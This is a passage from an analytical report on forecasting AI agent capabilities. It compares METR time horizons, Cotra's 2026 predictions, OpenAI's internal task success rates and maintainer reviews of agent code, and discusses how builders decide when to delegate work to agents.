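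A test called TasteVal has since given a reason to doubt that estimate. Each model proposes experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent runs every model's experiments, so the score depends on the choice of experiments. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 reached the best human result with less than half the computation. Eight tasks with measurable outcomes are a narrow sample of research, and the best human in this test may not be among the best in the field. Still, the result came only nine months after the estimate of several years, so the resources each attempt takes may not hold agents back for long.

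### How far behind are the other fields?

METR has found that horizons in other fields have so far grown about as fast as in software. If that continues, the formula for the time needed to reach a target horizon also gives how far one field lags behind another. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, each factor of ten between two fields' horizons means a lag of about a year. If agents can do 40-hour tasks in software but only 24-minute tasks in another field, the horizons differ by a factor of 100, so that field is about two years behind.

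Todd also thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. One of his examples is Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work. GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of its tasks in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. He also reports that a year ago, financial models built by AI contained too many spreadsheet errors to be useful, and that AI can now often produce useful projections at the first attempt.

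Redwood Research is less optimistic about judgement, meaning the ability to make good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward, such as choosing how to structure a program. It suggests that models acquire judgement mostly in the first phase of training, when they learn to predict text, and that this phase has improved two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If horizons for judgement-heavy work double every nine months instead of every 3.6, closing a 100-fold gap takes five years instead of two.

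Todd and Redwood Research therefore disagree mainly about the growth rate, and METR's results support Todd. But METR can only measure horizons on tasks that someone can score. Todd's examples have a similar limitation, because a legal task is easier to check than most of what lawyers do once lawyers have written down what a good answer must contain. Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in maths and code, which is another reason not to assume that every field is improving at the same pace.

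The disagreement matters less than it seems for a forecast of up to a year, because on either view a field with a 100-fold gap will still be well behind in December 2027.

### Designing tests and judging arguments

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes two tasks that depend heavily on judgement. In one, the test-design task, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared the results with human performance.

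That verdict seems to contradict another in the same Newsroom America article, where METR is reported to have rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design and models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both verdicts can be true if the bar is a minimum standard and "useful" means something more. For example, a design could be coherent and possible to build, but not one that METR would spend its own time and money on.

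The two descriptions lead to different forecasts. The number of useful designs was zero a year ago and is still zero, which suggests no progress, while the ratings show clear improvement. If quality on some scale rose from 20 to 60 in a year and a useful design needed 70, the count would have stayed at zero all year and might start rising within months. It might also stay at zero for much longer if the last improvements are the hardest. Two ratings a year apart aren't enough to determine which is more likely. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

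The record for judging arguments is longer. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which is probably also the source of the November result. LMCA contains more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and the benchmark measures how closely their scores agree.

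Models still do worse than people, but they have improved steadily for three years. Todd extends the trend since 2023 and finds that they would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Even if this forecast is right, models may not be able to do original philosophy by then, because recognising a good argument is easier than inventing one.

### Ten predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do in five fields by the end of the year. For each field, she chose a task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), gives the results as of August 13. She used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help find and assess the evidence.

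| Field | 80% task | August | 20% task | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
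| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell on Steam | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an acclaimed one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Done in spirit |

For the video and game design tasks, a person could give the AI only a one-paragraph description. For the Pokémon task, the agent could use only a general scaffold and could not have been trained on that game, because Cotra wanted to see how well it could learn while playing. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which she thought was not far from a typical ten-year-old's time.

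In Slay the Spire, a card game that demands more planning, agents with a scaffold built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

Mathematics was furthest ahead of Cotra's expectations. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, and in the weeks around it agents settled more than a dozen open research questions with results that proof checkers confirmed. She had given the research paper only a 20% chance. Some people told her that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone, so she called the outcome ambiguous but thought AI had met the prediction "in spirit". AI has advanced much further in mathematics since August, so the only remaining doubt is about the writing.

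Both logistics tasks, the birthday party and the wedding, require agents to deal with other people. Fable thought an agent had probably organised a birthday party already, though nobody had published it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. She suspected that an agent could do it with a more elaborate scaffold and more computation than a child's party justifies, which would make the task too expensive to count as agent-executable. She thought agents' poor reliability and judgement would cause serious trouble with the wedding.

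In December, Todd reported that Claude could now make five-minute music videos from a single prompt. These are long enough for Cotra's 80% task, but music videos don't need a coherent plot, so they don't quite settle whether AI can do it. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) mentions an AI short film, *Thanksgiving Day*, that won a public vote at a competition. People could have done much of the work on that film, so it is only weak evidence about what AI can make from one paragraph.

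The same report is also relevant to the birthday party, which involves ordering food and decorations. A year earlier, it had predicted that purchases by agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales. It found no retailer that had reached that share, although the founder of one company, Instinct, reported about $1 billion a year in transactions. Agents can evidently buy things, so whether they can handle the party may depend more on dealing with guests and parents than on shopping.

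Cotra's overall impression was that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected, so twelve months of expected progress would take eight or nine months. Logistics and video were progressing about as she had expected, and playing and designing games were a bit ahead.

This doesn't necessarily mean her probabilities were too low. Five tasks with an 80% chance and five with a 20% chance should produce five successes on average. If we count the four-minute film and the research paper as successes and the birthday party as a failure, five of the ten have happened. Her average Brier score is then 0.16, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from these probabilities. With only ten tasks and several doubtful cases, this is weak evidence either way.

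### Are forecasters choosing the easy tasks?

Cotra points out that her own list is biased, because she chose the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. This problem affects nearly all capability forecasts, since a question needs a clear outcome to be scored, and clear outcomes also help agents. The Olympiad has numbered problems and official marks, so the result was known within days. By contrast, the State of AI Report gave only partial credit to its prediction that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery, because several groups had announced discoveries but experts disagreed about how significant they were.

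Cotra gave probabilities for these tasks and not for work in general, so this bias doesn't make her forecasts wrong, but we can't apply her 30 to 50% to an ordinary office job. Agents are probably improving more slowly at tasks that nobody turns into forecasting questions, such as calming an angry client or deciding which project to cancel.

However, the bias misleads forecasters who think agents are overrated as well as those who think they are underrated. Cotra and the Redwood researcher both knew that verifiable tasks favour AI, but still underestimated progress on them. The Redwood researcher expected a factor of four and found about 20, while Cotra gave AI a 20% chance of producing research mathematics that it then produced within months. A forecaster who corrects for easy specification by lowering every forecast will therefore underestimate agents on the tasks they do best. Separate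 forecasts for verifiable and messy tasks are safer.

### Three jobs of 40 hours

Porting a code library, reconciling a company's accounts, and planning a wedding for 100 guests would each take a competent newcomer about 40 hours. Reconciling accounts means comparing the company's own records with its bank statements and explaining every difference. With the horizon now at about 43 hours, a forecaster who looked only at length would give an agent roughly an even chance at each job, even though the jobs are very different in other ways.

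| Feature | Code library | Accounts | Wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Existing tests | Totals must match, but wrong entries can still add up | None for whether the couple will be happy |
| Instructions | The old code shows what the new code must do | General rules plus the company's own habits | The couple discover some wishes along the way |
| Feedback | Minutes | Minutes for totals, days for questions | Days for replies, months for the final result |
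| Context and people | Little | Staff who can explain odd payments | Couple, families, guests and suppliers |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Some computing time | Low on a copy of the books, high after filing | Lost deposits and perhaps a spoiled day |
| Independent parts | Many | Many, by account and month | Few, since date, venue and guest list affect each other |

The library is probably agent-executable today if it has thorough tests. Redwood Research found agents especially good at replicating existing software, and Willison's agent did a similar port a year ago. The 43-hour horizon is probably too pessimistic here. The chance of success would be lower if the library had few tests or its maintainers insisted on easily readable code.

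An agent doing a company's accounts can match most payments to invoices and check its work against the bank balance. But the totals would also match if it recorded a repair as a new machine, or invented an entry to cover a missing £300. Finding the real explanation may mean asking the one employee who remembers the payment. A company with complete digital records and written rules could reasonably plan for an agent to do the whole job within six to twelve months. If a company relies on employees' memories to explain payments, the agent would do most of the matching, but a person would still have to resolve the exceptions.

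The wedding is likely to become agent-executable last, even though no single step is difficult. An agent can write invitations and compare caterers, but it can't test a seating plan on the families or find out in advance whether a photographer will be reliable. If the venue cancels, the agent may have to renegotiate everything else. Cotra's 20% probability for 2026 already looks too high, and another year of growth in software time horizons wouldn't by itself solve these problems.

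The couple could make the agent's job much easier by booking a hotel's standard wedding package. One supplier would then provide the room, food and decorations at a fixed price, and the agent would mainly have to track replies, dietary needs and seating. That is much closer to organising the birthday party, which agents may already be able to do.

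## How far do benchmark forecasts carry over to real work?

Data on how well agents do real work now exist, but only for some kinds of work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well agents do the jobs that the companies' own staff assign them, and software maintainers have graded agents' code as they would a colleague's. In both cases agents do much worse than you would expect from their benchmark results. People who rely on benchmark forecasts need to know whether agents are also improving more slowly at real work, or improving at the same pace from a lower starting point.

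### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's November figures include two bands of task length, and EconoTimes reports both.

| Time a person would need | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, agents became better at the longer jobs than they had been at the shorter ones.

These rates are less reliable than METR's. OpenAI explained in its September post that an AI agent classifies each job as a success or a failure. The company sorts jobs by an estimate of how long a person would take, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. Suppose that out of 100 jobs, 40 succeed, 47 fail and 13 are unclear. The published rate would be 40 out of 87, or 46%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 53%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures from the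 two posts aren't directly comparable.

The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If both kinds of job were equally long, and success fell with length as it does between the two bands in October, the time horizon for monitoring would be about 40 times the horizon for serving code. Monitoring jobs may well be shorter, which would make the true factor smaller, but there is still no single horizon for "real work", even at one company.

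OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed what they assign still applies when jobs are sorted by length, because two three-hour jobs can differ a lot in difficulty. If half the agents' jobs were monitoring and half were serving code, their success rate would be 52%. If researchers then made monitoring three-quarters of the jobs, the rate would rise to almost 66% with no change in the agents.

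The shift could also have gone the other way, toward harder jobs, which would make success rates rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change among users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

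The rates also cover only the work that researchers delegate. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote at OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying humans are "still central to AI development".

### Where the factor of 33 comes from

Naam argues from such data that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are far too long. At 80% success, he finds they are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

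The factor of 33 is the ratio of two estimates. The benchmark estimate is a model's score on Epoch's capability index, converted into a horizon on METR's scale. The company estimate is the task length at which agents would succeed 80% of the time, calculated from OpenAI's success rates.

METR's formula gives a rough estimate of the company side from the two bands alone. If the typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, doubling a task's length in October divided the odds of success by about 1.6, which makes *β* 0.66. The 50% horizon is 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. Naam's figures for September 1 imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, so his estimate for OpenAI is plausible.

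The benchmark side of the comparison is less certain. For the best models on September 1, the index implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes and 177 times Google's. METR's newest suite suggests a much shorter horizon. Kinniment and colleagues imply a 50% horizon of about 43 hours in late November, and METR's 80% horizons have tended to be between a fifth and a tenth as long as its 50% horizons. That gives an 80% horizon of four to nine hours, or roughly 20 to 45 times OpenAI's figure. The factor of 133 therefore looks too high. Naam also gets a factor of 33 by comparing each company's data with estimates for matching models instead of the best models anywhere, and this is about what METR's measurements would give.

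Naam also responds to the objections that the index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Matching the models answers much of the objection about Anthropic. The objection about impossible tasks is harder to dismiss. METR removes or repairs faulty tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for a result that no method can produce, or forget to give it access to a file. The agent will fail at such jobs however short they are. If one job in five is impossible, no agent can succeed more than 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon falls to zero even if the agent does everything else perfectly.

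The next table shows how much this could matter. It divides OpenAI's success rates by the share of jobs that are possible, then calculates the 80% horizon on those jobs.

| Assumed share of impossible jobs | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes | 4 months |

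A 30% share may be too high, but it would make the October horizon almost five times as long and reduce Naam's factor of 33 to about seven.

METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and contractors who worked on METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task it rates at 16 minutes might take a newcomer from 80 minutes to almost five hours. This difference could account for much of the gap.

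The gap still matters in practice, even if differences in how human time was measured explain most of it. A manager who wonders which of the staff's three-hour jobs an agent could take over is thinking of how long those jobs take people who know the code, so OpenAI's success rates are a better guide than METR's horizons.

### A late forecast or a wrong one

If the horizon for real work is shorter than the benchmark horizon by a constant factor, and both double at the same pace, then real work lags by a fixed amount of time, just as other fields lag behind software. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 means a delay of 18 months, and a factor of seven means ten months. A forecaster who knows the factor can make the predicted date later by that delay and keep the rest of the forecast.

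A difference in growth rate causes larger forecast errors because the delay keeps getting longer. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 and shows when that horizon would reach an eight-hour working day.

| Doubling time for real work | 80% horizon in October 2027 | 80% horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2¾ hours | spring 2028 |
| 5 months | 1½ hours | autumn 2028 |
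| 19 months | 25 minutes | 2034 |

METR's doubling time is 3.6 months, and the other two come from OpenAI's two bands. At 50% success, the horizon inside OpenAI grew from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. At 80% success, it grew only from 13 to 16 minutes, or one doubling every 19 months, if all the jobs were possible. Naam also finds slow growth at 80% success between June and October, and concludes that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

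Whether Naam is right depends largely on which of these two horizons one believes. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents nearly kept up with METR's trend, whose doubling-time interval extends to 4.9 months. The 50% estimate is also more reliable, because the October success rates of 46% and 35% are fairly close to 50% and far from 80%. Estimating an 80% horizon from those two bands requires extending the curve to much shorter tasks, and a share of impossible jobs can change that horizon's doubling time from 19 months to four. But Naam's reading hasn't been ruled out. Agents might be learning to finish longer jobs without becoming much more reliable on short ones, which would be bad news for companies that want to use agents' work without review.

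Evidence from other fields suggests that time horizons on real work are more likely to differ from benchmark horizons in length than to grow at a very different rate. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen, but horizons grew at similar rates across the fields it studied. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of how long the tasks take humans also found that horizon estimates can be far off while the doubling time barely changes. Both results come from test tasks, so neither directly shows how fast agents improve at work inside a company.

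For a forecast of up to a year, the starting level matters more than a moderate difference in growth rate. After twelve months, the rows for 3.6 and five months differ by less than a factor of two. Starting from a benchmark horizon that is seven or 33 times too long causes a much larger error. The best way to avoid it is to measure an agent on a sample of the actual work and extend the trend from there.

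### Passing the tests and getting merged

People can grade the same piece of software work in two ways. Automatic scoring runs tests on it. In holistic scoring, an experienced person judges whether the whole thing is good enough to use.

METR (2026) compared maintainers' reviews with SWE-bench's automatic tests for agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and found that maintainers rejected half of the fixes that passed the tests. The Decoder, a news site, reports that four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Some changes were poorly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't properly fix the problem.

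Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had merged. If they approved 80% of those and 40% of an agent's changes, for example, the agent's adjusted score would be 50%. The gap of about a half remained after this adjustment.

However, the agents had only one chance, while a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR therefore doesn't see the result as evidence of a fundamental limit. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only one round of comments.

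Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check one particular fix, so they can reject a different fix that works just as well. A forecaster therefore can't assume that halving a benchmark's published score will give a realistic one.

A stricter standard can shorten a horizon by far more than it lowers the success rate. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes whatever their length, they would never accept more than 50% of an agent's work. An agent could then have a 50% horizon of several hours under automatic scoring and none under the maintainers' standard. This is one reason fairly ordinary differences in quality can produce ratios as large as Naam's. For work that people will review, it makes more sense to forecast the acceptance rate for jobs of a given length.

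The maintainers' verdicts may also have improved more slowly than the test scores, though METR has weaker evidence for this than for the gap in level. Slower improvement would make sense if companies train agents mainly to pass tests, because the tests don't reward readable code.

### Did AI make developers faster?

From February to June 2025, METR also ran a trial to measure how AI tools affect real work by experienced open-source developers. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Developers took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

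The best model at the time had a time horizon of almost an hour on METR's suite. But a task that takes METR's newcomers an hour might take a maintainer only 3 to 12 minutes. For such short tasks, explaining the problem to an AI and checking its answer could easily take longer than doing the work.

Those tools are long out of date. In August 2025, METR began a new trial with more developers and newer tools, and published an update in February. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so on their own these results don't rule out the possibility that AI had no effect.

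METR (2026) no longer trusts this design, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five faster tasks, AI cuts the time for the remaining six from six hours to five and a half, and the trial would measure a saving of only about 8%.

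METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes the problem that many developers now run several agents at once. If a developer runs three tasks side by side that would each take an hour alone, and all three finish after 90 minutes, each task seems slower even though the developer has completed three hours of work in an hour and a half. Johnston and colleagues found that each week, more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point. METR concludes that the newer models probably speed developers up considerably, and by more than the raw data show.

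METR is looking for other ways to measure the effect. One of its researchers, Thomas Kwa, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If agents need twice as many lines to do the same thing, for instance, eight times as much code accomplishes only four times as much. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

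OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, and METR has found that people's estimates of how much AI helps them can be quite unreliable. Still, an agent that fails at more than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs can be very valuable if its users can quickly spot the failures and fix or discard them.

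### Why use lags behind ability

People don't necessarily hand a job over to an agent once it can do the job. Someone may have to check the work. A team whose reviewers can read 20 code changes a day will release at most 20 a day, whether its agents write 30 or 300.

An agent also can't reconcile a company's accounts until someone gives it access to the bank records, and a careful company will first want to limit what else it can see or do there. The company remains liable for the agent's errors, so it pays the penalty if the agent files a wrong tax return. Finally, people have habits, and an accountant who tried an agent a year ago and found that it made many mistakes may not have tried one since.

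None of these obstacles shrinks by half every 3.6 months. A new model can make checking easier by making fewer mistakes, but its release doesn't change the terms of an insurance policy.

Figures on Codex use suggest that such obstacles matter. Johnston and colleagues report that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, while use elsewhere is lower and more uneven. Outsiders can use Codex too, so the agent's ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference. OpenAI's employees probably have easier access to company data, less worry about the cost, and many colleagues who can show them how to use it.

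Once those conditions are in place, habits can change quickly, even among people who don't write software. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025, though that doesn't mean they did 13 times as much legal work.

Use of AI agents can grow faster than their abilities when it starts from a low level. Active Codex users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, doubling at least every 2.6 months on average, and growth was fastest outside Codex's original audience of software developers. Forecasters who expect slow adoption can also be badly wrong, as the underestimates of AI revenue in 2025 showed.

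## How do people who build with agents act on these forecasts?

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, tells founders to design for the model they expect in six months, because a new model often arrives before a product is finished. In Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* (2026), he advises them to look for work that models do badly now but will soon do well. He warns that a team that designs for today's model will lose to a competitor that designed for the next one.

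Others who build with agents give similar advice, with different lead times. Kevin Weil, when he was OpenAI's product chief, told founders whose products barely worked to give the models a couple more months to improve, according to Lenny Distilled, a collection of interview quotes. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the finance-software company Ramp, builds for the models he expects in three to six months. In Anthropic's *Q&A* with Ramp, he says a product built for today's models "might already be too late by the time you ship". Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, recommends building products that don't fully work yet, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else*.

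### Where the advice worked and where it didn't

Claude Code is the best-documented success. Cherny built the first version in September 2024, when models could do little more than complete a line of code. Colleagues used it for routine commands and small tests, where mistakes did little harm. According to Versolexis's transcript of the Y Combinator interview, Cherny said it wrote perhaps 10% of his code when it was released in February 2025. It has written all of his code since Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November. His bet on better models succeeded, but it took nine months from the release and 14 from the first prototype.

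Cherny also had an advantage because his employer trains the model, while most founders have to guess what the next one will do. Wu says in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that Anthropic's teams often meet to discuss what they expect from the next models. Cherny's result is also narrower than it sounds. He told Platformer, in *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, that coding is "solved" for the fairly small, new programs he works on, but not for the large, complicated ones that many companies have.

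Some people who work with agents expected too little of them. In Anthropic's *Q&A* with Spotify, a programmer with 30 years' experience says he thought it might take two years before he could do without a code editor, but two months later he had stopped using one.

Cherny's own wrong predictions were mostly about what users want, which a forecast of model capabilities doesn't cover. He once expected something better to replace Claude Code's text-only terminal within three months, but people still use it. He later judged that the model had become reliable enough for Claude Code to hide the list of files it was reading, but users complained, and his team added a setting to show the details. Wu didn't see why anyone would want to control an agent on their laptop from their phone, but the feature became popular.

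These cases probably make the advice look better than it is. Anthropic sells the models that Ramp and Spotify use, and interviewers rarely seek out founders who ran out of money while waiting for a model. Sengottuvelu acknowledges this danger, saying that Ramp's product also has to work today or there won't be a business.

Builders therefore have to decide how much to invest in scaffolding. Cherny estimates that extra scaffolding improves performance by perhaps 10 to 20%, until the next model erases the gain. Anthropic has cut the instructions that Claude Code gives its newest models by 80%, while older models still get the full version. But the gain from scaffolding can be much larger. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly twice as high on SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffolds as with a simple one. Weil also thinks that too many startups rely on one giant prompt, when several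 models working together would be more reliable. A scaffold that takes a week to build can easily be worth the effort, even if the next model makes it unnecessary in three months.

### Keeping a private set of failing tasks

Teams that build with agents need to know which of their own tasks agents will soon be able to do. Public benchmarks can't show this, so teams keep private tests.

The team begins by collecting real tasks that agents now fail. When Sengottuvelu got access to Anthropic's Fable, he gave it some of the hardest problems in Ramp's main program. He wants his staff to keep the problems a model can't solve and try them again on the next one. Keeping the tasks private makes them less likely to end up in a model's training data. The set should also include some tasks that agents already do well, in case a new model does them worse.

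For each task, the team writes down what counts as success, how long a person would need, and how much an attempt may cost. It then runs the agent and records how it fails. Ramp studies individual traces, which are logs of an agent's steps, and compares them with the steps the agent should have taken. If the agent lacked a file or a tool, the company can provide it now. If the agent had everything it needed and still made a bad decision, the task may have to wait for a better model. It also helps to record how good the failed work was, because quality can improve for a long time before the first success.

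When a new model comes out, the team runs the whole set again, with several attempts per task. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. The table shows what an imaginary online shop's records might look like.

| Task | Passes out of 10, March model | June model | September model | Trigger | Planned change |
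|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a reported bug | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | The agent tries every bug first |
| Match payments to invoices | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | The agent does the matching and staff handle exceptions |
| Negotiate with a late supplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | None yet |

Agents' success at bug fixes has moved from "sometimes" to "usually" and passed the trigger, so the shop changes how it works. Their success at payment matching has moved from "never" to "sometimes", which makes it a good choice for the next product or process to design. The shop can ignore the negotiation until the next release.

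Setting the trigger in advance keeps the team from expecting too much after one impressive result, or from letting an old failure stop them from trying again. Cherny said his brain was sometimes still stuck six months in the past. He once searched for a memory leak by hand while a colleague asked Claude Code, which found it first.

The right trigger depends on what happens when the agent fails. According to *Kevin Weil*, a set of notes on his ideas, Weil thinks a product needs a completely different design depending on whether the model is right 60%, 95% or 99.5% of the time. At 60%, the product might offer drafts for a person to choose from, while at 99.5% it might act alone. For routine automations, Wu argues in *Cat Wu on AI Product* that the real benefit comes only when the success rate reaches 100%, because until then someone still has to watch them.

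A team whose trigger is a high success rate needs to test the agent many more than ten times. To be 95% confident that the agent succeeds more than 95% of the time, the team needs to see 59 successes in a row. For the same confidence in a success rate above 99.5%, it needs about 600.

Anthropic used this kind of trigger for code review. At first, people reviewed every change to Claude Code. Once the automated reviewer was catching all the problems in certain files, the team stopped reviewing those files by hand. This took more than six months, and people still review changes to the most critical parts. If a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the test set, so later versions of the reviewer have to catch it.

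Private test sets also become saturated. Cherny gives every new model the same tests, and Fable was the first to pass them all. Willison, who talks to many people who build with agents, says he now finds it hard to think of tasks the best models can't do. Wu can still name one, which is building a polished feature. Fable can make a feature behave as she specified, but the spacing may be off and the design isn't yet a pleasure to use. People have to judge qualities like these, so tests for them are slower to rerun.

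### Why "sometimes" is the most useful sign

In a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery*, Weil says that models typically go from never doing a task to doing it 5 or 10% of the time, and six to twelve months later they succeed 60 or 80% of the time.

A success rate of zero is little help in predicting when a task will become possible. Ten failed attempts are consistent with a true rate of 3% or one in a million. A single real success shows that the task is possible with the tools and instructions the agent has. Reinforcement learning could then improve the agent on such tasks, since it needs some successful attempts to learn from. If a program can check the results, even a low success rate may be useful immediately, because the agent can try again.

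Agents usually succeeding at a task is a more reliable sign, but it comes late. By then competitors can see it too, and a team that starts building will release its product months after the ability became common.

Weil's estimate of six to twelve months for a task to go from 10% to 60% success is probably on the short side. That rise multiplies the odds of success by 13.5. On the two-to-eight-hour jobs that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents, the odds roughly tripled between March and October 2026. At that pace, a task at 10% would reach about 45% after a year and 60% after 16 months. Weil gave no count of tasks that stayed at 10%, and people remember the ones that improved quickly. But a single task can improve faster than an average over many, because agents tend to either solve a given task nearly every time or fail it nearly every time. A team can reasonably start designing for a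 task that agents only sometimes complete, as long as it can wait longer than Weil suggests.

### When does it pay to delegate?

A task can be worth delegating long before the agent is reliable. The cost calculation for the sales tax bug also works in hours. Suppose a person needs *h* hours, the agent costs as much as *a* hours of that person's time, and checking takes *c* hours. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the job, delegation pays when the success rate *p* satisfies

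p > (a + c) / h

Suppose a job takes a person four hours, running the agent costs the equivalent of 15 minutes of that person's time, and checking the result takes 45 minutes. The threshold is then one hour out of four, or 25%. If better automatic tests halve the checking time, the threshold falls to about 16%, even if the agent doesn't improve.

The threshold rises quickly if some failures get through. If each failure causes *d* hours of damage on average, in addition to the work of redoing the job, the condition becomes

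p > (a + c + d) / (h + d)

If *d* is four hours, the threshold is 5/8, or 62.5%. The average could be four hours even if the check misses only one failure in ten, provided each missed failure takes 40 hours to fix.

Cherny's travel bookings show why checking an agent's work matters. An agent booked eight flights and five hotels for him, and the only mistake was a hotel that cost about $5,000 a night. He noticed and told the agent to rebook it. Reading 13 bookings takes a few minutes, but missing that mistake could have cost him far more than the time the agent saved was worth.

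Going by the two bands in OpenAI's data, its agents probably succeeded on 13% to 23% of four-hour jobs in March and 35% to 46% in October. With the figures in this illustration, delegating such a job would have been a loss in March and a gain in October if the check caught every failure, but still a loss in October if failures did four hours of damage. If the odds of success keep tripling every seven months, the success rate will pass the 62.5% threshold in spring 2027. A team could improve its checks in the meantime, which might make delegation worthwhile sooner.

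### The expenditure horizon

The delegation formula assumes that the agent either finishes the job or fails, but many jobs have no such end point. For example, a program can usually be made a little faster, so developers have to decide how much to spend on the agent before paying a person instead. They can't get that amount from METR's time horizon, because METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail and doesn't fully specify a budget.

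In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets because they find the easy improvements cheaply. They then run out of ideas, and above the horizon a person achieves more for the same money.

METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. METR used interviews with leading contributors and AI estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that a person needs about 16 hours to cut the training time by 1%. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500. METR then gave each of six models 32 graphics processors, a budget of up to $10,000, and a record set in March 2026 as a starting point.

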